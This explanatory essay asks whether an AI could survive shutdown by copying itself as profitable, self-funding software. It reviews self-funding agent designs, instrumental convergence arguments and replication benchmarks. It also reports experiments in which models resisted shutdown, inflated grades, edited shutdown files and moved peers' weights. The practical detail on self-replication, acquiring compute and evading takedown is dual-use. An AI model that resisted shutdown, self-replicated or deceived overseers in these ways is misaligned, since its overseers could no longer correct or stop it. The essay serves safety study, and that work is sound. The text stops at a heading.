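# Whether an AI that wants to survive could copy itself as profitable software to avoid being shut down

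## The scenario and the terms needed to follow it

An AI system is software that runs on computers somebody owns and pays for. The owner can usually stop it by ending the program or letting the account lapse. AI safety researchers worry about a system that pays for itself. It would hold its own money, earn more, rent the machines it needs, and keep copies on enough of them that switching off one would not end it. Programmers interested in digital money have discussed a similar design since the 1990s, mostly with enthusiasm.

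In its simplest form, the scenario starts with a system intelligent enough to know that it is an AI and that it depends on machines humans built and electricity humans generate. Suppose the system also shows self-preservation, meaning that it acts to keep itself running, whether survival is its goal or only a means to finishing some other job. Fighting humanity for control of the power stations would be hard and risky. An easier course is to keep a cryptocurrency wallet, find an income and quietly pay its own server bills. The money might come from mass-producing junk blog posts, fraud, remote work, or cryptocurrency mining, which means doing the computations that secure a digital currency's ledger in return for new coins and fees. A more careful system would spread redundant copies over many servers behind an anonymous network address. On this view, the system would even have a stake in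 human society continuing, because it relies on people for hardware and electricity.

People do each of these things every day. It is harder to say whether a program can do all of them without help and for long enough, and the answer depends on what the program consists of.

### Weights, harness and money

The systems in this scenario are language models. A model's weights are the file of learned numbers that training produces, and anyone who has that file can run the model. Open-weight models, such as those in the Chinese Qwen series, are ones whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access to the models over the internet.

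Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. It uses compute, usually time on graphics processors (GPUs). In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on two. A rented GPU costs money every hour, even when the model earns nothing.

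A model by itself only turns text into more text. To act, it needs a harness, the ordinary software that connects it to tools and keeps it working in a loop. The model and harness together are called an agent. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) calls the harness "scaffolding" and describes how the loop works. The harness sends the model a prompt that states a goal and lists the available actions. The model writes out its reasoning and then an action, such as a computer command. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and sends it back to the model.

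Air and colleagues say that to copy itself, an AI must transfer its weights, harness and prompt. A copy that has all three, and a machine to run on, needs nothing more from the original. An agent that reaches its model over the internet could easily copy its harness, prompt and saved notes, but those copies would stop working once the company cut off access to the model.

A model also can't inspect its own weights from the inside. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that it normally can't read them without a harness that has access to the file system where they are stored. Claude and GPT models have no such access, so Air and colleagues tested them by having them install a Qwen model's weights instead. This measures how well they can set up a working model on another machine, but the model being copied is Qwen, so Claude would not preserve itself this way.

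The software would also need a way to hold money and pay for compute. Banks check their customers' identities, and a program has no identity documents. A cryptocurrency wallet is a set of cryptographic keys, and Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stress in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that whoever holds the keys controls the funds, with no need for a verified identity. Software can hold these keys. It still has to find sellers of compute who accept cryptocurrency, and Qu and colleagues point to model-access services and cloud providers that already do.

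Propensity is whether a system tries to do something, and capability is whether it would succeed if it tried. Experiments often measure one and deliberately remove the other. A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, so Kinniment and colleagues, who were measuring only capability, had a human overseer rewrite refusals. The overseer replaced "I cannot complete this task" with a statement that the model would make a plan, and the model usually carried on from there. Success under those conditions is not evidence that the model would have started the task on its own.

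### Why deleting one copy is not enough

Copying a weight file takes little effort and produces an exact duplicate, as Hintze notes. There is no original that matters more to delete than any other copy, so Air and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot contain a spreading agent at a single point and must disable every copy. Qu and colleagues similarly observe that persistence becomes a property of the lineage rather than the individual program.

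The lineage lasts if it starts new copies faster than defenders shut down old ones. Suppose 1,000 copies are running and defenders shut down 10% of them each week, which is the takedown rate. The lineage must then start 100 new copies a week to stay at 1,000. If it replaces only half of the copies it loses each week, the population halves in about three months.

However, copies that rely on the same things can fail together. If ten copies run on one cloud account, the provider can shut them all down by closing it. Copies that draw on one shared wallet all lose their funding if somebody empties it. Exact copies also have the same faults, so a trick that exposes one may well expose the rest.

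A stored file is also different from a running program. Weights on a disk do nothing and cost almost nothing to keep. Many people already have copies of popular open-weight models on their disks, so those models have survived in a limited sense, without doing anything to bring this about. The scenario adds a running agent, with its own money, memory and aims, that nobody manages to stop.

### The covert version and the open version

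Two quite different stories go under the same description, and much confusion comes from arguing about one with evidence from the other.

In the covert version, the system has no accountable owner. It rents servers with its own wallet, under a false name or none, or breaks into other people's machines. Mining cryptocurrency on a hacked machine is called cryptojacking, and the victim pays for the electricity. The main threat to the system is detection. Hintze thinks current models are so large and expensive to run that their covert spread would be easy to notice, but that better hardware and algorithms could change this.

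In the open version, people know what they are running and run it because it pays them, so the system does not need to hide. A host, meaning anyone whose machine runs a copy, has a reason to restart the program after a crash and to object when someone wants it removed. But a court can use the hosts' names and addresses to act against them, and hosts can drop the system for something more profitable.

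Systems also differ in how much they must earn. A covert system on rented machines must meet the break-even condition, meaning that its expected income at least equals its running costs. On stolen machines it has almost no bills, but it loses each machine once the owner notices. An open system must earn more than its costs, with enough left over that the host prefers it to other uses of the same GPU. Qu and colleagues sketch one such arrangement, which works like a tax. Each copy keeps a private wallet for its own expenses, and when the balance passes a set threshold, it sends part of the surplus to a wallet it shares with the developer. They expect designs that pay the developer to appear before fully independent ones, which seems right, since someone has to build the system.

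### Early proposals for self-funding software

The early history is almost entirely about the open version. Back (1998) proposed a market in processor time, bandwidth and disk space where programs would cover their own costs, in *autonomous agents*, a message sent to the Cypherpunks mailing list on 12 January. The programs could send their profits back to their creators or spend them on spreading. In the same message, Back asked whether his readers would let such a bot loose on their own systems, and warned that it might use its money to get into a position to break into a series of machines.

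Back's market lacked money that a program could hold, which Bitcoin supplied in 2009. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent*, the idea of bitcoin-using agents came from a 2011 forum post by a user named julz, and the programmer Gregory Maxwell then developed it. In *StorJ*, Maxwell (2011) imagined a file-hosting service that runs itself. Users pay in bitcoin for each day of storage and each download, and the service deletes any file whose balance stays negative too long. An instance of the service with money to spare rents space from another hosting company and starts a second instance there.

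In Maxwell's essay, the program isn't intelligent enough to find new hosting companies itself, so it buys that knowledge from people. A human investor offers a script for installing StorJ on a new service and puts up the full cost of the new instance. The parent program tests this child, sends it customers, and takes a share of its profits. If the child fails to pay or customers complain, the parent shuts it down and keeps the funds. If the child does well, the investor gets the money back with interest and the child takes control of itself. In the Bitcoin Wiki's account, such an agent dies by going bankrupt, when its balance runs out and the hosting company deletes its account.

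Mike Hearn, a Bitcoin developer and former Google engineer, applied the idea to physical machines. *Mike Hearn discusses autonomous agents at Turing Festival 2013* (2014) mentions an earlier London presentation in 2012, and Duivestein (2014), in *THE FUTURE OF MONEY*, dates the Edinburgh festival talk to 23 August 2013. Hearn's best-known example, a thought experiment, is a driverless taxi that owns itself. In the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?*, the car pays for its fuel, insurance and repairs and hires human programmers to improve its code. Profitable cars pool their surplus to order new ones from a factory, and each new car pays off a "birth loan" to the cars that funded it.

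David Bailey, a car-industry specialist whom the BBC consulted, doubted that any of it would happen. He argued that big fleets would buy and build more cheaply and out-compete cars that owned themselves. His objection applies to AI with little change, because a self-funding system must compete for customers with companies that run similar models at enormous scale.

At the end of 2013 Vitalik Buterin, soon to be known as a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, asked what stops a program's host, the owner of the machine it runs on, from shutting it down or rewriting it to send him all the money. Buterin (2013), in *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation*, answered that the program must run across many machines at once. He suggested splitting the wallet's key among, say, 1,000 computers so that any 501 of them, but no fewer, could jointly sign a payment. The work grows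 with the cube of the number of machines, and Buterin put the practical limit at roughly 1,000. Only the core of the program would run this way, and outside contractors would do the harder thinking. An AI that runs entirely on one host's computer has no such protection, and the host may be able to take its wallet.

Buterin also relayed a comparison that suits the open version well, in which Bitcoin itself is an early prototype. At the time, its protocol paid 25 bitcoins to some member of its "workforce" roughly every ten minutes. These people keep the network running for the coins, without anyone having to order them to.

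### From simple programs to AI agents

These designs had almost no intelligence of their own, but by 2023 language models had made it reasonable to ask whether software could do the parts that Maxwell had reserved for humans. Kinniment and colleagues, at the testing organisation METR, named this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has it to the extent that it can make money, buy compute, install its own weights and harness on new machines, improve itself, and notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another. They left out stealing the weights from the developer because they wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful if the weights leaked.

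They built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks, all of which they judged easier than the full feat. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. None finished setting up a bitcoin wallet, though one created a wallet and then got stuck in a loop looking for its credentials. Another agent, told to make sure its harness always restarted after a failure, tested its work with a command that would have killed its own process if it had been running on that machine. Those models are long obsolete, but the four-part definition is still used.

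Anthropic and OpenAI both included autonomous replication in their safety policies but later reduced its role. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from its thresholds for stricter safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases.

Some developers are now building such agents deliberately. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to February 18, 2026* (2026) reported that Conway Research had launched the Automaton, an open-source agent. Conway Research's *Automaton* describes an agent that creates a wallet when it first starts, switches to a cheaper model when its credit runs low, and stops when its balance reaches zero. A successful agent funds a child with its own wallet. Under the rules, an agent must let itself stop running rather than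 harm anyone. The Automaton is intended to be a self-sovereign agent, meaning an AI system that funds and maintains its own operation without continuing human participation. However, the design doesn't establish that any copy has covered its costs. The agents also run on Conway's own cloud service, which offers models such as Claude and GPT, so Conway or the model providers could cut them off.

### Four separate questions

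The scenario bundles together four claims that people often accept or reject as one.

The Automaton's designers wrote survival into its instructions, so it is easy to see why it would try to keep itself running. It is harder to tell whether a system would do so if nobody had told it to survive.

Whether an AI could copy itself is an engineering question that researchers can test in a laboratory, provided they state which parts the agent copied and how much help it had.

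An AI that is very good at copying itself might still earn too little to cover its costs. The evidence on whether it could cover them is mostly what an hour on a GPU costs and what people will pay for the work the GPU does in that hour.

How long the program survives doesn't determine how much harm it does. It might run for years, doing honest work for strangers and paying its server bills, without hurting anyone, or it could do a great deal of damage in a weekend.

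## Why an AI system might try to keep running

An AI system could come to resist shutdown in three ways. Staying on may help it finish some other job. A developer may have told it to survive, as Conway Research told the Automaton. Or many slightly different copies may be running at once, some of which happen to pay their bills and restart after a crash. Those copies outlast the others, even though none of them ever had a preference about surviving.

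The remedy depends on why the system tries to keep running. Anyone who controls its prompt can delete a sentence about survival, but deleting it won't help if resistance to shutdown follows from having almost any long-running goal. It also won't stop selection, which depends only on which copies last.

### Survival as a means to something else

The idea that survival is useful for almost any goal is called instrumental convergence, because systems with very different final goals would converge on the same intermediate ones. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) credits it to Steve Omohundro, who wrote about it in 2007 and 2008, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who took it up in 2012. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, retells the standard example of an AI that runs a paper clip factory. The AI may not care about survival for its own sake, but it can't make paper clips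 once the owner unplugs it, so it has a reason to stop the owner.

Suppose a system expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if it runs to the end and nothing if somebody stops it first. If it estimates a 20% chance of shutdown, its expected result is 80 units. If placing a copy on a second server would cut that risk to 5%, the expected result would rise to 95 units, so the copy is worth making if it uses up less than 15 units. More generally, resisting shutdown is worthwhile whenever it uses up less than 100 units multiplied by the reduction in risk. A shopkeeper makes the same calculation when deciding whether to buy a better lock, and it doesn't require a fear of death.

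Small changes to the assumptions reverse the answer. Salib notes that people tend to stop running a model once they have a better one. If the successor would achieve 90 of the 100 units, shutdown loses only 10, and the copy is worth 1.5 units. If the attempt to copy itself has a one-in-five chance of alerting an operator who then certainly shuts the system down, the expected result drops to 76 units, and the system does better by not trying. It also won't try if it values obeying its operator at more than 15 units.

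Whether an AI would try to keep running also depends on how long its task takes. *Instrumental Convergence*, a recent paper by proponents of the argument, compares survival and similar goals to refuelling, which almost every driver must do sometimes, whatever the destination. But a driver going around the corner doesn't stop for petrol. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Pausing to hoard resources or improve its own mind would delay the milk.

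Gallow's broader complaint is that the usual argument treats "this would be useful to have" as if it meant "the system will go after it". A billion dollars would help most people with most of their plans, yet few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. Thorstad distinguishes the same two claims in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The arithmetic above accounts for the difference only because it includes a term for the downsides of resisting, and nobody knows how large that term is.

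The argument also depends on the AI having a single goal that determines everything else it wants. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that evolved agents, including humans, have no such single utility function. It is far from clear whether a language model has one.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the argument. It uses Markov decision processes, which describe the possible states of the world and how each action leads from one state to the next. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a terminal state, so an agent that enters it stays there and collects the same reward forever.

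The proof does not depend on which reward function the agent has. Any reward function that makes shutdown the best place to end up can be turned into one that makes the agent avoid shutdown, by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some other state where the agent could settle. Since there is only one shutdown state and usually many others, the reward functions that favour staying on outnumber the rest.

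Suppose an agent can settle in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and each state gets a different reward from a set of four. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of the 24 possible assignments, and in the other 18 an optimal agent keeps running. Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as an example, with a ghost to the left that will kill the player at once and thousands of other final states in other directions. Most reward functions make it best not to go left, even though most of them look nothing like Pac-Man's real scoring. The researchers conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them, if physically possible.

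The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. In the paper's main example, an agent that looks only one step ahead has no tendency to keep its options open. The proof covers optimal policies in finite environments, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal. The proof also gives equal weight to every rearrangement of the rewards, while designers try to choose good ones.

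*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers even decision-makers that don't choose optimally, as long as changing their settings can change their choices. In one toy example, the decision-maker's setting is a number from one to six. It picks option A if the number is one and option B otherwise, so five of the six settings lead to B. The result doesn't cover a decision-maker that picks A whatever its settings. It therefore wouldn't cover a model trained to accept shutdown whatever its goal, which is roughly the kind of model developers would like to build.

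Gallow considers a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. This is the assumption most generous to those who expect an AI to seek survival. Gallow finds that Sia would lean towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards acts that give her more choices later. But he finds no better than even odds that she will choose what promotes her own survival.

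The two results look contradictory because they define outcomes differently. Turner and colleagues treat shutdown as one state with one reward, compared with many other states. Gallow attaches desires to whole ways the world could go. The world could go many ways after a machine is shut down, and random desires are as likely to favour some of those futures as futures in which the machine is still running. So the case for a survival drive is stronger if the system cares about its own actions, which end when it is shut down. The case is weaker if the system cares about how the world turns out, unless it also thinks the world will go worse without it.

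Even if AI systems are biased toward keeping themselves running, the bias might be small. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines several strengths of convergence. In the strict version, a randomly generated agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked option than the lower one, so a 51% chance would be enough. In the absolute version, the agent is almost certain to choose the higher-ranked option. Predicting what one particular system will do requires something close to the absolute version. A slight bias matters more in a population of thousands of agents, because a few that try to keep running may be enough to start a line of copies.

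*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) takes Gallow's result to show that more specific assumptions are needed, including technical ones about how a system is built. That seems right. The theorem makes resistance to shutdown unsurprising in a far-sighted optimiser with a long-running goal, but it can't show that a given language model is such an optimiser.

### Selection without desire

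In their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that this worry confuses intelligence with the drive to dominate. They describe intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and use it in pursuit of a goal, and say it doesn't supply the goal. In their account, animals have a survival instinct because of natural selection, which AI systems never went through. Zador and LeCun add that even among animals, intelligence doesn't always come with dominance. Orangutans are among the cleverest animals but live largely solitary lives, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy.

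This is a good argument against a built-in survival instinct, but it doesn't apply to the paper clip factory, where the system has no such instinct and resists shutdown because it has work to finish. The argument also depends on AI systems being made the way people have made them so far, and self-funding copies would change that.

Selection requires only that copies differ, that new copies inherit the differences, and that the differences affect how long a copy lasts or how many others it starts. Suppose there are 1,000 earning agents, and 10 of them have a quirk in their prompt, perhaps because of a typing error, that makes them spend any spare money on a second server before anything else. The 990 ordinary agents decline by 5% a week as owners lose interest and accounts lapse, while the quirky population grows by 10% a week. After a year there are about 70 ordinary agents and 1,420 quirky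 ones, so 95% of the agents behave as if they were determined to survive.

People can select for traits in software without meaning to. A host who keeps the programs that made money last month and deletes the others favours whatever traits the earners share, which might include being hard to turn off. But selection requires variation, and perfect copies are identical, so differences would have to come from elsewhere, such as owners editing prompts or agents rewriting their own. Agents with unusual traits must also find enough paying work to multiply, and if nearly all agents lose money, nearly all lineages will end regardless of their traits.

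### How models behave when shutdown is at stake

Laboratory experiments can test whether a model resists shutdown and whether it does so without being told to survive, but not this kind of selection if each trial ends after one task and leaves no descendants.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models control of a service on a Kubernetes cluster in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. Kubernetes is standard software for running many replicas of a program across a group of machines, and a one-line command starts more replicas. Each model attempted two tasks ten times each. In the load-balancing task, requests piled up and the agent had to restore its service to a healthy state, with no mention of replication in the prompt. In the service-maintenance task, an automatic process kept removing the agent's replicas to save resources.

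Zhang and colleagues recorded how often each model made more replicas than the task required, which they call the overuse rate. They describe more than half the models as having a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication.

| Model | Overuse rate, load balancing | Overuse rate, service maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
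| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (no extended thinking) | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

In the load-balancing task, Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 replicas in ten trials and never exceeded the required number, while Qwen 2.5 made 66 and exceeded it every time. In the service-maintenance task, the pattern reversed. Zhang and colleagues interpret the change in the Claude models as a response to a threat to their survival. But the prompt for that task gave the agent the "primary mission" of keeping its core service continuously available. An agent that launched extra replicas, or moved the service out of reach of the process that was removing them, was following the prompt, though to excess. The Claude models also ran outside the cluster and were accessed over the internet, so none of those replicas contained Claude's weights.

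A variation on the load-balancing task comes closer to isolating self-preservation. Zhang and colleagues first forbade four of the models to use any cluster resources, then kept the ban but added that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. o4-mini replicated in two of ten trials with the ban alone and in three with the threat added, while its overuse rate rose from zero to 20%. These increases amount to only one or two trials. The threat made no difference to Qwen3-32B, which replicated in nine of ten trials both times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet obeyed the ban completely. Zhang and colleagues write that both Claude models did, but their results table shows Claude Sonnet 4 replicating in every trial.

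*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave seven models jobs at a fictional company called OpenBrain. A model had to grade another AI's work or manage the server that held the other AI's weights, and doing the job honestly would lead to that AI's shutdown. Nobody told the models to prevent the shutdown, but all seven sometimes did, for example by inflating grades, editing the file that controlled the shutdown, or moving the weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro moved a peer's weights in up to 97% of trials, and in one case it changed the date on the file so that it would qualify for transfer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly and argued that its peer deserved an appeal.

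The same study found much lower rates of self-preservation. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials when it was alone and in an average of 31% when a peer was present. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner". A wish to stay on doesn't fully explain the difference, because that wish should be just as strong in a model that is by itself.

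*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication on five of the models, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. Its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different numbers when it ran that model again. The replication also swapped the AI peer for a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. Across the four models in this comparison, the protection was about as strong for the human as for the AI. That counts against loyalty among machines as the explanation and fits better with a model that has learned not to harm colleagues and applies the lesson where it shouldn't. The original researchers offered this as one of several explanations, but Dawn Song, who led the work, told Kahn that they don't know which is right.

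The models often seem to know that they are going against their instructions. When Kimi K2.5 misbehaved in the replication, it almost always noted the conflict in its written reasoning and gave a justification. *Peer preservation in LLMs* also cites an incident outside the laboratory, in which OpenAI's internal agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had set up a message board without permission and took unauthorised actions to help one another.

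### How much depends on the prompt

Google DeepMind research from March 2026, summarised by Kahn, suggests that earlier cases of blackmail and sabotage by threatened models came largely from prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve the goal. Without that language, the risk that a model would scheme to preserve itself fell to almost nothing. The team added that companies almost never use such language in practice. Song replied that her team's prompts contained no such language, so it can't explain the peer results.

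*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes later work at DeepMind, in which an automated system generated simulated workplaces and looked for sabotage. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the scenarios, and in up to 8% when the system searched harder for misbehaviour. In one scenario, the model had to summarise a budget spreadsheet containing a recommendation to replace it, and it sabotaged the task in 6.2% of runs. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut the rate to 0.2%.

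That drop is hard to interpret because the deleted sentence was both a threat and a dramatic cue that might set off role-play. Without the threat, a model that really wanted to survive would also sabotage less. Sabotage fell further after a second edit, in which the software removed phrases that called the model "a powerful agentic AI" in a "sandboxed environment". Those phrases don't change what the model stands to lose, so their effect suggests role-play.

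DeepMind also tried to test models without dramatic invented scenarios. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models ordinary coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code, where they would have an opportunity to scheme. One task was to review changes to a monitor that checks models for scheming. Gemini didn't scheme unprompted, but it sometimes did when the researchers gave it a hidden goal, or a prompt that encouraged it to be goal-directed and aware of its situation.

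This is the best evidence that current models, left to do normal work, don't look for ways to survive. It covers one family of models and a setting in which nobody mentioned survival. It is much less reassuring about self-funding agents, because the people who build them tell them to survive. The Automaton's survival instructions are the kind of prompt that DeepMind's researchers had to add. In the discussion under the DeepMind post, a member of the team argued that a model this sensitive to trigger phrases is effectively misaligned, since people won't manage to avoid all of them.

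### Whether a copy counts as survival

An AI that wanted to keep running might not achieve that goal by copying itself, depending on whether the goal covers copies or only the original system.

Suppose the system in the earlier example, with 100 units at stake and a 20% risk of shutdown, needs only one running copy to earn the full 100. If its goal is simply that paper clips exist, it doesn't matter which copy makes them. Adding a second copy with its own separate 20% risk leaves only a 4% chance that both stop, and raises the expected result from 80 to 96. The original then has much less reason to defend itself, because removing its own risk entirely would add 4 units, compared with 20 before the copy existed. A system with many copies could therefore have little reason to protect any one machine.

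If a system values only the paper clips it makes itself, a copy's output does not count toward its goal, and the copy competes with it for steel. Salib argues that self-referring goals like this are the likely default. Rewarding a system whenever anyone anywhere made a paper clip would teach it very little, so training rewards what the system itself does, and the goals it learns are likely to keep that form. Shutdown would also set back goals of this kind the most, so the systems with the strongest reason to avoid it would gain the least from copying themselves.

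Salib leaves aside whether a copy is the same individual, which seems reasonable for predicting behaviour. That behaviour depends on whether the copy's work counts towards the AI's goal or only its own work does. Nobody has shown that today's language models have stable goals of either kind.

A further problem, and the main subject of Salib's paper, is that a changed copy may not share the original's goals. A system that depends on its earnings will be under pressure to change, since customers leave older models for newer ones. Salib imagines an AI that was rewarded in training for making paper clips but learned to value bending metal into paper clip shapes. The AI trains a more capable successor with the same rewards, and the successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting. The successor is better at making paper clips, but to the original it is a rival that wastes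 metal. Salib concludes that an AI able to foresee this would put off improving itself until it knew how to pass on its goals, which is the same unsolved problem that humans have with AI.

An AI's goals are hardest to preserve in a new model when they are stored in billions of learned numbers that neither people nor the AI can read. Preserving them is easier if they are written in the prompt, which can be copied exactly, though the new model may interpret the same words differently. When the Automaton switches to a cheaper model, it keeps its wallet, notes and instructions, but a different model generates its decisions. Whether the Automaton has then survived depends partly on how survival is defined.

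Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent would mind having its goals changed. Gallow's results include a bias towards keeping one's present desires, which supports Salib's view. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has that goal to fail at.

Selection would still favour the less careful systems. If half the agents in a market refuse to alter themselves, for Salib's reasons, and the other half accept any change that raises their income, the cautious agents keep their goals but gradually run out of money. The others go on paying for servers, and after enough changes they may be pursuing something the first copy would have tried to prevent.

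## How an AI system could copy itself, and what tests have shown

An AI system can outlive the machine it runs on only if a working copy exists somewhere else. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts self-replication as complete only when the agent, without human supervision, has put its weights, application code and runtime environment on another machine and the replica works. Much of the difficulty lies in the runtime environment, which is the supporting software a model needs before it can answer anything.

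### What a working copy needs

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), from Fudan University in Shanghai, divides self-replication into four steps. First, the agent gets access to a target machine. Second, it transfers the weights and the harness code. Third, it installs any missing software and starts an inference server, the program that loads the weights and answers requests. Fourth, it starts the harness and connects it to that server. The copy must also keep working if someone destroys the original. Installing a different model without a harness does not count as self-replication, because that model could not copy itself again.

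The target machine needs enough memory as well as enough disk space. The weights of the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model that Air and colleagues used take up about 119 gigabytes, too much for one 80-gigabyte GPU. Few servers on the open internet have suitable GPUs. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, a team led from the University of Toronto, worked around this by putting the full model only on captured machines with a GPU. Weaker devices ran a lightweight agent that sent its queries to one of those machines. This lets a lineage of copies use almost any device, but the weaker devices lose access to the model when the GPU machine that serves them goes offline.

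A copy also needs the original's instructions and memory. Without the saved notes, it would have no record of its accounts or what it had promised customers. It then has to keep running, which means restarting after a crash, renewing the rental and repairing whatever an update breaks. Most experiments stop well before that point. Air and colleagues counted a success once the new copy answered a request. That is a reasonable endpoint for a laboratory run, but it doesn't show whether the copy would still be running a month later.

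### Copying the model or only its instructions

Many agents don't contain any model weights. OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, runs agents whose individual character is stored in a few text files, while a company supplies the model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay about these agents, estimates the files' size at about 50 kilobytes. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up a terabyte.

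On a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, the text files would take a fraction of a second to send. The 119-gigabyte Qwen model would take about 26 hours, and the terabyte more than nine days. A data-centre connection a hundred times faster would cut those times to about 16 minutes and a little over two hours. So the size of the weights is a serious obstacle on household connections but a minor one between data centres.

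In the essay's harmless example of instruction copying, Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to put a copy of itself on a cloud service. While she sleeps, it uses her login to create a virtual server, downloads OpenClaw, copies its personality files across and starts the new instance. Current models can easily do this. It becomes worrying if Alice has stopped paying attention, or if the agent does it on an account that nobody watches.

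BobClaw's copy still depends on whoever runs the model, which is why Pan and colleagues left GPT and Gemini out of their tests. According to the essay, however, an agent can move to another provider or to an open-weight model, though at the time only the most advanced models could work as long-running agents.

A small experiment suggests that an agent's manner of speaking and self-description can move between models. In *persona self replication experiment*, researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to support a persona that had circulated in online communities. The persona then directed its own transfer to ordinary GPT-4o, and afterwards to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from a different company. The original persona had trouble telling the transferred version from itself. An agent that has to earn money would also need to keep its skills, but moving a persona to a weaker model doesn't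 transfer the stronger model's abilities.

An agent built on an open-weight model can copy itself without sending the model's weights. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent worked out, without anyone suggesting it, that the same model was available on Hugging Face, a public library of models, and downloaded it from there. Such an agent can send just a few text files containing its instructions, plus the name of the model to download, and still end up with a copy that no company can switch off.

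A model with no access to its own weights might instead train a successor. Hintze asked nine leading models to write a small program that trains a neural network to reproduce that program. Five succeeded, and the copies reproduced in turn. But the network in Hintze's own version had only about 1.2 million parameters and had learned only the program. When Hintze tried the approach on a real language model, the 600-million-parameter Qwen3-0.6B, a single copy required billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and days of GPU time. The copy learned the program almost perfectly but only part of the original model's knowledge. Hintze concludes that large models can't yet reproduce this way, for technical and economic reasons.

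### Ways onto another machine

An agent can break into a machine, rent one, or run on one whose owner has chosen to install it. To break in, it must find a machine that is poorly defended and powerful enough to run the model. To rent one, it needs an account and a means of payment. It avoids both problems if an owner installs it, but only a person who wants the program will do that.

Most of the recent experiments involve breaking into computers, because they were run by security researchers, who worry about computer worms. The profitable-software scenario depends much more on renting computers and on people willing to host the software. The experiments are still useful because once an agent has access to a computer, the remaining work is largely the same however it got in.

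### Tests that gave the agent a machine

RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, separately tested the skills an AI would need to copy itself. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues wrote 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, setting up on new compute, and persisting there for long periods. They tested five leading models and judged that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded on many components and were improving quickly. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when allowed ten attempts at each task.

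An agent that passes tests of the separate steps may still fail to do them in sequence. If a job has eight steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes the job 43% of the time, unless it notices and fixes its mistakes.

Pan and colleagues tested the whole sequence. They gave 32 models the same simple harness and told each to copy itself onto a new machine, with ten attempts per model. Eleven succeeded at least once. Two models, with 32 billion and 123 billion parameters, succeeded in 70% of attempts, and a 14-billion-parameter model that can run on a good home computer succeeded in 30%. Models with better general ability tended to succeed more often (a correlation of about 0.69 with scores on a public benchmark).

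In these trials, Pan and colleagues showed that small models could install themselves on a suitable machine that somebody had already set aside for them. The researchers had deliberately left some packages off the list of required software, and the agents had to discover which ones were missing. In one successful run, Qwen2.5-72B began with a vague three-part plan and filled in the details over 32 steps as it explored its own files. However, the "new machine" was a container, a walled-off part of the same physical server, with a data-centre GPU assigned to it, and the instruction gave the agents the address and login details.

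Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. The Fudan models all date from 2024 or January 2025. Air and colleagues cite AI Security Institute figures showing that measured replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. RepliBench's reassuring result also applied to models that are now several generations old. By May 2026, researchers had combined the steps and added a break-in.

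### Tests in which the agent broke in

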